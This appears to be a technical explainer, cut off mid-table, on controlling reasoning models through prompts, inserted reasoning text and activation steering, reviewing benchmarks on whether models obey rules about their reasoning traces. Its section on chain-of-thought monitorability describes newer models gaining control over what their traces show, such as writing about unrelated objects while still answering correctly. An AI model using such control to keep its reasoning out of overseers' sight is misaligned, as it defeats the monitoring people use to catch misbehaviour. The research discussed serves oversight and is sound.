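# Controlling reasoning models by prompt or by hidden state, and why prompts fail in long reasoning

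## What are the ways to control a reasoning model while it runs?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 family and DeepSeek's V4 Pro all work this way in late 2026. The reasoning can be many times as long as the answer. Someone who wants the model to follow a format, language or safety rule therefore has to make that rule hold across a long stretch of text.

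There are three ways to control a reasoning model while it runs. People can write instructions into the prompt (prompt control), insert their own text into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there (mid-reasoning insertion), or change the numbers the model computes as it produces each word (activation steering). None of these methods changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers set by training, so removing the prompt, the inserted text or the edit restores the original model on the next run. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that activation steering belongs beside prompting and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as a way of adapting a model, in this case through local edits to its internal state.

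### From prompt to final answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The context window is the longest sequence the model can handle. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of one million tokens and can produce up to 128,000 tokens per request. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, the model's reasoning and its answer all count toward the context window.

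A reasoning model's output has two parts. The reasoning trace is the text between two special markers that open and close the model's thinking, and the final answer is everything after it. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a paper on mid-reasoning insertion, writes the process as two lines, with x for the prompt, r for the trace, y for the final answer and LM for the model:

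rᵢ = LM(x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

yⱼ = LM(x, r, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Each token of the trace depends on the prompt and the trace so far, and each token of the answer depends on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far. Neither depends on who wrote the earlier tokens, so text can be inserted into the trace and the model will continue from it.

A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide to GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* gives a default limit of 64,000 tokens for the trace and answer combined, which developers can raise to 384,000.

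The model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers called the hidden state or activation. The layer updates this hidden state by adding information from earlier tokens, gathered through attention, and the output of a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

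Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between tokens, and it amounts to a weighted reading of what came before. The current token's hidden state yields a query q. Every token it can draw on has a key k and some content to pass along. The weight on token j is

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight, and the result is the average of the tokens' contents under those weights. The weights always sum to one. A layer runs many such readings in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

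### One request and three points of control

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* gives the example of a user who wants an itinerary written without commas. With prompt control, the rule is part of the request. A developer can strengthen it by adding the reminder "Ensure the answer does not use any commas" to the same message.

In mid-reasoning insertion, the software that runs the model writes a sentence such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" directly after the marker that opens the trace. The model then continues as if it had written the sentence itself. The experiments made this sentence by adding a fixed prefix to the original order, which turned it into a first-person resolution. A small program can also insert the sentence later, by watching the most recent tokens for a trigger, such as the closing marker or a word like "wait",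 and appending the sentence when the trigger appears. The paper's general scheme also lets the program rewrite parts of the trace. Its main experiments insert the sentence at the start, which worked best of the positions tried.

Activation steering uses no words. The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one chosen layer. The steering vector v has as many numbers as h and represents a direction associated with the behaviour. The steering strength α is a number that sets how far to move h along that direction, and a negative α reduces the behaviour. The result, h′, replaces h, and the rest of the model computes from it as usual. In a toy model with three numbers per hidden state, h = (0.4, −1.1, 0.7), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2 give h′ = (0.4, 0.9, 0.7).

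For the itinerary, v would be a direction that separates comma-free writing from ordinary writing. Researchers commonly estimate such a direction by comparing hidden states on examples of each. This third version is hypothetical, since the 2025 paper goes no further than insertion. But formatting is a realistic target, because Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered the format of final answers that came after reasoning.

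The formula assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a hidden state is roughly a sum of concept directions, each with its own coefficient, plus a remainder. If that is right, adding αv raises the coefficient of one concept. It also changes the coefficients of any other concepts whose directions overlap with v, so a vector meant to remove commas might also shorten sentences or drop lists of places that an itinerary needs.

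### Fixed text, late text and a repeated push

A prompt comes before the reasoning trace. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the prompt's hidden states don't change as the trace grows. The instruction can affect token 10,000 only through attention, either directly or through the text in between.

The attention formula shows roughly what that requires. If an instruction takes up 12 tokens of a 120-token prompt and every key matches the query equally well, the instruction gets 10% of the attention weight. After a trace of 11,880 tokens, the total is 12,000 and the instruction's share falls to 0.1%. But real matches are unequal, and a token's weight grows exponentially with its score (the number inside the exponential). The instruction would get 10% again if its tokens scored about 4.7 higher than all the others. Training can therefore counteract this dilution, but only experiments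 can show whether it has done so in a given model.

Like a prompt, text inserted during reasoning is made of tokens and influences later tokens in the same way. But it can appear just a few tokens before the point where it matters, such as the start of the final answer. A program can also choose the wording based on the reasoning so far, which is impossible with a prompt written beforehand.

A steering vector can be added at every token, so its direct effect doesn't depend on the model attending to an instruction thousands of tokens back. Zhu and Zhu also applied steering over just a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and in some runs only at that token. After that, steering could affect the output only as a prompt does, through attention to the altered hidden states and through the text the model had already written under their influence.

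A prompt can also state a condition, such as "no commas, except inside addresses". With a single vector applied at constant strength, the only setting is that strength, so conditional control requires an extra mechanism that decides when to change it.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a recent product feature for sending GPT-6 models further user messages while a response is running. The server queues the message, finishes the current output item and any hosted tool work under way, and then starts a continuation that includes the update. The new text enters as a user message and not as part of the trace, so the feature is a form of prompt control and, despite its name, is unrelated to activation steering.

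### Who can use which method in late 2026

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but inserting text into its reasoning requires an interface that accepts a partly written trace. The main providers differ on whether they allow this.

Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request supplies the opening of the model's reply, and Anthropic tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead. Older Claude models allowed this "prefilling", but not in extended thinking mode. Developers cannot rewrite a finished trace either. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks to stop competitors from training models on it. On Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, the interface also checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Developers who edit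 the system prompt partway through a conversation get an error unless they choose to drop the affected reasoning.

OpenAI's hosted models are similarly closed. OpenAI provides summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning instead of the raw tokens. For the newer family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes directing the model with prompts, a reasoning-effort setting and mid-turn messages, but describes no way to supply a partial reasoning trace. Google's position is less clear. Its *Thought Signatures* says that the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models may return encrypted representations of their reasoning, which developers should pass back unchanged. This prevents developers from editing an old trace, but does not settle whether Google would accept the beginning of a new one, and the rule predates Gemini 4.

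DeepSeek is the exception among these four. Its interface returns the trace as readable text, and a beta feature lets the user supply a partial trace for the model to continue. The user could put the no-commas sentence directly in that partial trace.

Activation steering requires more access, because the user must read and overwrite hidden states while the model runs. DeepSeek's interface and the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI document for developers accept only text and settings. In practice, an outsider needs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine, where a few lines of code can intercept a layer. The same access makes insertion easy. OpenAI has released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle their full trace, which its hosted models do not offer. Companies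 can also steer their own closed models internally.

Public comparisons of the three methods therefore come mostly from open models, often small ones. The 2025 insertion paper, for example, used QwQ-32B and versions of R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. We can only infer from results on such models how the methods would work on the strongest closed systems.

### What the experiments measure

The rule against commas applies only to the final answer, so a program that checks it would pass a comma-free itinerary even if the reasoning trace was full of commas. Other instructions apply to the trace itself, such as reasoning in French or keeping the reasoning short. A model may follow one kind of instruction well and the other badly, and most studies test only one kind.

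Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives a current example of the second kind. Developers can add the line "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message. Claude Fable 5.1 usually complies, but in Anthropic's tests the line did not stop Fable 5.2 from producing reasoning at medium effort and above. The company recommends lowering the effort setting instead. Anthropic inserts the effort value into the prompt, so this setting also reaches the model as text, presumably text it was trained to follow.

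Outsiders can't see a closed model's reasoning trace, so they can check this sort of instruction only by whether the model reasoned and how many tokens it used. They can't check the trace's wording from a summary, because a summary without commas is no evidence that the trace has none.

The first measure for either kind of instruction is the compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy the instruction. IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts, uses rules that a program can check, and the 2025 insertion paper counts a prompt as a success only if the response meets every rule in it. A response that follows two of three rules scores zero, so these rates are lower than rates counted rule by rule. For qualities a program can't check, such as tone or harmfulness, researchers use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes affect the score.

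A model can easily comply with an instruction if its text doesn't have to make sense. For example, it can avoid commas by repeating one word for a page. Studies therefore add a coherence score, in which a grader judges whether the text is fluent and sensible. This score matters most for activation steering, because a large enough α can push hidden states far outside the range produced in training.

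Fluent text can still be wrong, so researchers measure retained ability, meaning how well the model does its ordinary tasks with the control switched on. The insertion paper measures this with SEP, a dataset that pairs a main task with data that may contain a hidden stray instruction. A language model judges the quality of the main task when no stray instruction is present, which gives a "utility" score from 0 to 100. Zhu and Zhu compare control with general capability across a range of steering strengths and durations. This is fairer, because testing at a single setting makes a method look harmless if the steering is gentle and powerful if it is harsh.

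The last measure is persistence, or whether the effect is as strong at token 20,000 as at token 200. Testing it requires an uncontrolled run of the same length for comparison. Anthropic notes that the amount of thinking per request tends to fall as a conversation grows, even when no one asks for less. Without the comparison run, an instruction to think less would appear to have caused that decline.

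## Do reasoning models follow instructions about how they reason?

Most of the models that researchers tested up to early 2026 rarely followed instructions about how they reason. They followed simple rules for the final answer more than half the time, but usually broke the same rules in the reasoning trace, and they broke a few rules for the trace every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does much better on traces of moderate length.

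Most of the evidence comes from two test suites, ReasonIF and CoT-Control. Both add one simple instruction to a problem with a known answer, then check whether the reasoning trace follows it.

### The same rules in the trace and in the answer

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 300 questions with one instruction. The questions come from five existing test sets. GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science) are fairly easy, while AMC and AIME (American mathematics competitions) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) are harder.

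There are six types of instruction. The last column of the table, calculated from the benchmark's design, gives the score a model would get if it ignored the instruction and reasoned in English as usual.

| Type | What the trace must do | Pairs | Score from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Use only one named language, out of seven | 52 | 27% |
| Word limit | Stay under a given number of words | 53 | Up to about 20% |
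| Disclaimer | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" | 49 | 0% |
| JSON | Put the reasoning in JSON, a structured data format | 47 | 0% |
| Uppercase | Use English in capital letters only | 43 | 0% |
| Commas | Use no commas | 56 | Probably near 0% |

A language-identification tool checks the first type, and simple programs check the rest. The score is the compliance rate, which is the share of traces that pass.

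To compare the trace with the final answer, the researchers ran every question twice, with the same rule both times. In one run, they prompted the model to format its reasoning according to the rule. In the other, they prompted it to write out its reasoning between two tags in the final answer and apply the rule there.

The six models were all open-weight and ranged in size from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to the full 671-billion-parameter R1. On average, they followed instructions 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% in the final answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highest in the final answer, at 78.7%, but scored only 25.0% in the trace.

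Kwon and colleagues tested whether the models failed to follow these instructions because they didn't know which text counted as "reasoning". They gave three models a prompt that named the markers around the trace, but this made no significant difference.

Compliance varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 followed every language instruction, but no model produced a compliant trace for JSON or for uppercase. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models in the test, followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its final answers, so it could understand the instruction and write JSON but didn't apply the instruction to its trace.

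### What the word limit can tell us

Kwon and colleagues set a separate word limit for each model, because results from a single limit would have been hard to interpret. Eighty words is plenty for a model that normally writes 60 and close to impossible for one that writes 5,000. They gave each model the questions without the instruction and set its limit at the 20th percentile of its trace lengths. A model that ignores the limit should therefore pass about 20% of the time, so only a score clearly above 20% suggests that the instruction had any effect.

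The paper's main text describes a separate limit for each model, but according to its appendix, the benchmark uses gpt-oss-120b's limits throughout because that model usually wrote the shortest traces. For the other five models, the limit is probably tighter than their own 20th percentile, so they would usually score below 20% if they ignored it.

The language instructions have a similar floor. Fourteen of the 52 asked for English, so a model that always reasons in English passes 27% of them. Kwon and colleagues report that every model scored above 27% on this type, but the weakest may have done little more than reason in English as usual.

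In total, a model that ignored all 300 instructions could still score about 8%, by passing 14 on language and around 11 on length. The average of 15.6% is not far above that. A model that passed every language instruction and failed all the others would score 17.3%, so a good part of the average may come from language instructions. For most of the other rules, users would have been right to expect no effect from putting the instruction in the prompt.

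### Harder questions, second chances and further training

Compliance in the trace also tended to fall as questions got harder. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its trace compliance across the five question sets. The two were positively correlated in all six models, with an average correlation of 0.784, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect straight line. The correlations ranged from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for gpt-oss-20b, but each is based on only five points, so the exact values don't mean much.

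Trace length could also explain the correlation, because hard questions tend to produce long traces, and a long trace has more chances to contain a comma. When the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation stayed positive for every model, but it dropped from 0.863 to 0.335 for Qwen3 and to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1. Length may explain most of the pattern for those two models, but it explained almost none of it for the two smallest.

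Compliance in final answers also fell on hard questions. Qwen3's compliance was 69.8 percentage points higher in the answer than in the trace on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME. Its trace compliance tended to be lower on the harder sets, so its answer compliance must have fallen even further for the gap to narrow.

Pointing out the mistake helped somewhat. When a trace broke its rule, the researchers showed it to the model, said it had not followed the instructions, and asked the question again. Counting these second attempts, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Some rise was guaranteed because the researchers reran only the failures. The models also tended to write less the second time, apparently because they were reviewing an earlier attempt instead of solving the problem from scratch. This brought many traces under the word limit,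 so part of the increase came from the change in task.

Further training improved compliance more than asking again did, at least for some rules. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b to follow the instructions. They used programs to add capitals, JSON and disclaimers and to remove commas, and GPT-4o to change the language and length. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 of these examples. Its trace compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance rose from 0 to 0.35 for uppercase, 0.14 for the disclaimer and 0.09 for JSON, but it fell for the word limit.

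Training on another 715 examples brought the overall score to 0.44 and reversed the loss on the word limit, but accuracy fell to 0.68. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the training questions came from a different source than the test questions. If they are right, the drop is a fault of the training data and is little evidence of whether obeying a rule makes reasoning worse, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of obeying the rule.

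Training on a few hundred examples improved compliance when rewording the prompt did not, which suggests that the models lacked training more than capacity. The improvement may also extend to other rules. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned open reasoning models on ReasonIF's instructions and found in early results that their compliance on CoT-Control rose meaningfully.

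### What raises and lowers compliance

CoT-Control, the larger of the two suites, comes from *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 paper by university researchers and OpenAI staff ("chain of thought", or CoT, is another name for the reasoning trace). The suite has 14,076 tasks, although OpenAI describes it as having "over 13,000". The problems come from five established benchmarks and include exam questions, software bugs and tool use.

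Some of the instructions tell the model to leave something out, such as the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics problem. Others tell it to add something, such as a given word at the end of each sentence, or to change its style, such as by writing only in lowercase. Banning a relevant word differs from banning commas because the model may need the word to think the problem through.

The researchers tested 13 leading models. Compliance in the trace ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to OpenAI's March 2026 post about the work, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time in its trace and 61.9% in its final answers. The conference version's abstract gives 5% for the same model on instructions like the chromosome rule. The two figures may cover different instructions, but in both cases the model failed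 at least 95% of the time.

These scores look lower than ReasonIF's, but the two suites use different rules, and ReasonIF's scores include a fair amount of behaviour that would have occurred without the instructions. The gap between trace and answer is more reliable because it appears in both suites.

OpenAI notes that models often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain the failures. When the rule bans a word, a remark about breaking it can itself be the violation.

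The paper also looked at what makes compliance better or worse:

- **Model size.** In two families of open-weight models, larger models complied somewhat more often. The benefit tapered off at the larger sizes.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This is training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. The researchers tested successive saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, and found that compliance fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of this training. They also found lower compliance after reasoning training in four model families.
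- **Reasoning effort.** The same model complied less often when it had more room to think.
- **Difficulty.** Compliance fell on harder problems, and was lower where the model needed the trace to get the answer right. This agrees with ReasonIF.

The last three are hard to tell apart because more effort and harder problems both tend to produce longer traces, and reinforcement learning often lengthens them too. The OLMo result compares a model with earlier versions of itself, which holds size and design constant. But it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and later evidence from OpenAI suggests the opposite for a much larger one.

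Kwon and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from how reasoning models are trained. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a correct final answer, and developers have paid little attention to what the trace looks like. This training does not teach a model to follow rules about its trace, and a habit that helps with mathematics can weaken whatever ability it had to follow such rules. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) looks for the explanation in the opening tokens of the trace.

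Better prompts did not solve the problem. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised compliance by at most four percentage points. An automated search for the most effective prompts found wording that raised compliance with the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. Models with low initial compliance gained the least.

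Such a search might still be worthwhile for a developer with one fixed rule, but ten rules might require ten searches. Wording had little effect in ReasonIF, which is a reason to expect only modest gains from each search.

### A defect for users, a reassurance for overseers

Kwon and colleagues treat low compliance as a defect. A user may want to read the reasoning in a language other than English, and a developer who pays for every token may want to cap its length. A fixed structure would let a program check each step. All of these uses depend on the model reliably following instructions about its reasoning.

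OpenAI's post presents the same failure as good news, because people who read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour can trust them more if a model has trouble controlling what it writes there.

I see no factual dispute between these views, only different uses for the trace. Both rest on a narrow sample of behaviour. ReasonIF gives models one easily checked rule at a time, while real users combine several and ask for things that are harder to check, like an academic tone. OpenAI warns that its scores could overstate or understate models' general control over their traces, because models control some features better than others.

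### Scores since GPT-5.4

OpenAI promised to publish CoT-Control scores for its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The technology outlet The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of its 10,000-character traces, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Up to GPT-5.4, stronger reasoning had brought almost no improvement in this control.

The picture had changed by September. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compares three of its models on traces of similar length, since longer traces are harder to control. For traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the compliance rates were:

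| Model | Compliance in the trace |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures come only from the suite's three question-answering sets, though OpenAI found that scores on those sets closely track scores on the full suite. The increase appeared in all three sets and for all eight types of instruction. The figures can't safely be compared with the GPT-5.4 figure, because 10,000 characters of English is very roughly 2,500 tokens, well beyond this range.

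In one of OpenAI's examples, models had to answer a physics question while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters throughout the trace, without mentioning the rule. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing, in ordinary lettering, whether and how to comply. GPT-5.6 Sol did some of this too, then wrote its calculation almost entirely in symbols, apparently to avoid the issue. GPT-6 Astra alternated letters from the start and throughout its work on the problem. All three got the right answer.

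A high compliance rate doesn't show whether a model can follow an instruction while using its trace to reason. In another example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Both older models named a candidate in their traces. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly. It evidently didn't need the trace to find the answer, so it could write whatever the instruction asked for. A user who wants reasoning in French needs the trace to follow the rule and also help the model reach the answer, which is harder. The alternating-letters example suggests that Astra can sometimes do this, and OpenAI reports that it can also follow complex rules over very long traces.

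Astra may not have been the first model to break the pattern of near-zero scores. In October, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace better than any current model, and that Gemini models generally do better than OpenAI's. According to Cheng, nobody noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because CoT-Control did not exist yet. The evidence is weak, since it is a forum comment with a chart and no account of the method, but it is a reason not to assume that every leading model before GPT-6 scored near zero.

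All of these high scores belong to closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot steer. The open models in ReasonIF were poor at following rules in their reasoning traces, so a study that finds steering better than prompting on a model like DeepSeek-R1 may be weak evidence about whether a prompt would work on GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI does not yet know why Astra improved. Its compliance rose during reinforcement learning, whereas the small OLMo model's fell. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. The improvement coincided with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which fits the example of the masked man. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)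 reported that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. Reasoning training therefore does not always reduce control, and a score from one generation of models is a poor guide to the next.

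## Why do prompts fail against trained habits?

A language model's probabilities for the next token come from a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. Training shapes these scores, so a trained default (what the model does without instructions to the contrary) is a set of probabilities that favours some tokens, often overwhelmingly. An instruction in the prompt shifts the scores, but the text changes only if the shift is large enough for the model to choose a different token.

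The odds of one token against another depend only on the gap between their scores, and changing that gap by s multiplies the odds by exp(s). Suppose an instruction raises a compliant token's score by 4.6 relative to the habitual one, which multiplies its odds by about 100. If the compliant token's odds were 1 to 2, they become 50 to 1, and the model nearly always complies. If they were 1 to 100,000, they become 1 to 1,000, and the model still appears to ignore the instruction.

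### The first word of the reasoning trace

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis found that, without any instruction about how to reason, Qwen3-32B had a 99.89% probability of starting its trace with the token "Okay", and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had a 99.52% probability. "Alright" had almost all of the remaining probability, and all other tokens combined had less than 0.01%.

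Adding a rule for the trace to the prompt lowered the combined share of "Okay" and "Alright" openings to 99.84% in Qwen and 99.77% in OLMo. All other openings became at least sixteen times as common, but still made up only 0.16% of openings in Qwen and 0.23% in OLMo.

On four of the tasks, a program can tell from a single token whether the trace has broken its rule. The rules were to write in capitals, to write in leetspeak (digits in place of letters, such as 3 for e), to begin each sentence with a given marker, and to number the sentences. Between 97.9% and 98.9% of failed responses broke the rule at the first token. For failed traces from Qwen3-32B and OLMo, the researchers recalculated the probabilities at that point with and without the instruction. The instruction raised the average probability of compliant tokens for every model and task, but their combined probability never reached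 0.25%.

At 0.25%, a model would start correctly about once in 400 attempts. Developers often divide the scores by a "temperature" below 1, which makes correct starts even rarer by favouring the most likely tokens more. At a temperature of 0.6, odds of 1 to 400 against a single rival token become about 1 to 22,000.

If habitual openings keep models from following instructions, banning those openings should raise compliance. Van Deventer and colleagues banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token. Average compliance across eight tasks rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo. Most of the tasks give partial credit, so these averages are not pass rates like those from ReasonIF and CoT-Control. OLMo's score for reasoning in Spanish rose from 0.06 to 0.78. Banning two English words is unlikely to have produced Spanish by itself, so the instruction must already have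 been having an effect.

The ban did little for some other tasks. Scores for numbering sentences stayed below 0.05 in both models, and Qwen's score for capitals rose only to 0.10. Adding a worked example to the ban brought the averages to 0.490 and 0.374. Qwen then scored 0.78 for capitals, compared with 0.03 with the example alone. But the ban and the example sometimes interfered with each other, and OLMo's Spanish score was lower with both (0.44) than with the ban alone.

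On several tasks, the model complied much better when its reasoning was started correctly for it. When the researchers supplied a single compliant token and scored only what followed, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.00 to 0.79 for numbering sentences and from 0.04 to 0.88 for Spanish. They suggest that the rest of the trace continues the pattern set by its opening, whether or not that opening complies.

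GLM-5.2, a much larger model, had a weaker habit. It opened with "The question," in 77.7% of responses without an instruction and 30.0% with one, and its average compliance from instructions alone was 50.0%. This fits the explanation, though GLM-5.2 also differs from the other models in ways besides its openings. The questions were also mostly easy, and compliance tends to fall on harder material. Of the 240 pairs of question and task in the main experiments, 224 came from tests of common sense and school science.

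### Why leaving something out is different

A trace that must avoid the word "chromosome" can begin with "Okay" and still comply, so the habitual opening is less of an obstacle. Banning that opening moved the score for omitting a word from 0.32 to 0.42 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.06 to 0.02 in OLMo. Supplying one compliant token made no real difference either.

The likely reason is that an omission leaves nothing in the text for the model to continue. A sentence in Spanish makes another sentence in Spanish more probable, but a paragraph without "chromosome" looks like any other paragraph. The model has to avoid the word at every point where it would fit. If it succeeds 98% of the time at each of 100 such points, only about 13% of its traces will omit the word entirely.

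The scoring exaggerates the difference, because one slip reduces the score for omitting a word to zero, while a trace with half its letters in capitals scores 0.5. Scoring explains only part of the difference, since avoiding the first person is also scored all-or-nothing but improves much more after a compliant opening. Impersonal prose is a style, which a model can continue. With 64 compliant tokens at the start, Qwen3-32B's score for avoiding the first person rose from 0.09 to 0.71, but its score for omitting a word rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

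A model's skill at following instructions to add or restyle is a poor predictor of its skill at following instructions to leave something out. Among the 12 models that Van Deventer and colleagues compared, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.96 for reasoning in Spanish and 0.00 for omitting a word. Scores on the adding and restyling tasks tended to rise together across models (average correlation 0.61), but their average correlation with scores on the two leaving-out tasks was −0.29. Twelve models are too few to establish a trade-off, but these results cast doubt on using a single overall compliance score.

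A ban also has to name the thing it forbids, which can backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that answers without a reasoning trace, 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "The capital of France is". The prompt told the model not to use that answer. The more probable the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway, from 5% of samples when the original probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. The fitted curve is

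P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban. It describes the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

Much of that variation reflects how far the ban shifted the probabilities. Among prompts where P₀ was at least 0.8, the forbidden word's first token had about the same average probability before the ban in failures (0.94) and successes (0.93). The ban lowered it to 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. Some gap is inevitable, since Rana counted a prompt as a failure when the model's most likely answer contained the word. Still, a strong default does not determine whether the ban fails, because the same wording can greatly lower the word's probability on one prompt and barely change it on another.

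Rana also checked whether the model was attending to the wrong words. The model gave the forbidden word more attention than the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Attention to an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Asking for something other than a helpful assistant

Developers train chat models to be knowledgeable, articulate and accommodating, but someone can request the opposite in a system prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that is playing a six-year-old but, when asked, gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. In their tests, Qwen2.5-14B solved 92.5% of school mathematics problems when told to act as a strong student and 91.0% when told to act as a weak one.

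Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured this sort of failure more broadly in *Inverse IFEval*. They listed conventions that models pick up from the example answers used in training, then wrote 1,012 questions that require breaking them, for example by giving advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, writing code without comments, or making deliberate spelling mistakes. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 2025 models they tested, scored 75.7% in English. The version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval benchmark but fifteenth on Inverse IFEval.

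The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored higher than the direct one, with 54.2% against 40.3% in English and 70.6% against 43.3% in Chinese. Reasoning first may therefore help a model break a habit in its final answer, even when it can't break habits in the reasoning trace. The overall scores combine quite different skills, though, so the category scores are more informative. One category, for example, tests whether a model detects that a multiple-choice question has no correct option, without an instruction to say so. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0% on writing code without comments but 32.6% on giving a set number of wrong answers, so the same model can override some habits much more reliably than others.

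The problem also appears outside benchmarks. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a GPT-4o agent for career reflection followed its system prompt. The agent kept to the requested one or two sentences in 72% of its replies. The prompt also asked for "gently challenging" questions, but the agent challenged users in only 1.2% of its turns, about as often as under an earlier prompt that never mentioned challenge. Different groups of people used the agent under each prompt, so the comparison between prompts is rough.

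The same study found that the agent praised or reassured users in 51.7% of its turns, which the researchers count as a failure. It is less clear that this is one, because the prompt told the agent not to be "overly agreeable" or validate everything automatically, and about half of its turns contained neither praise nor reassurance. The figure for challenge is better evidence that an instruction had no visible effect.

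### Amplifying the system prompt

If a system prompt shifts the scores in the right direction but not far enough, one remedy is to enlarge the shift. Dong and colleagues run the model twice for each token, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then choose the next token from

p = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

where softmax is the conversion from scores to probabilities given above, z_sys holds the scores under the developer's prompt, and z_def holds those under the default prompt. The number α sets the strength of the prompt, and α = 0 gives ordinary behaviour. Unlike the α in activation steering, it acts on the final scores and leaves the hidden states alone.

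Take the model playing a six-year-old, and suppose it has only two possible next tokens, one that begins a precise temperature and one that begins "really hot". With made-up scores, the calculation is:

| | Precise | Childlike |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the default prompt | 6 | 0 |
| Score under the child prompt | 5 | 3 |
| Probability at α = 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Score at α = 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability at α = 1 | 12% | 88% |

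By default, the childlike token scores 6 points below the precise one. The child prompt adds only 4 points, so the model still usually gives the precise answer. Setting α to 1 doubles the gain to 8 points, which puts the childlike token ahead. The method multiplies the prompt's shift by 1 + α, so it has no effect when the prompt causes no shift.

The researchers tried this on five tasks with five open-weight models. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are typical in showing both the gains and the costs:

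| Task | Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow formatting rules (IFEval) | Strict accuracy | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
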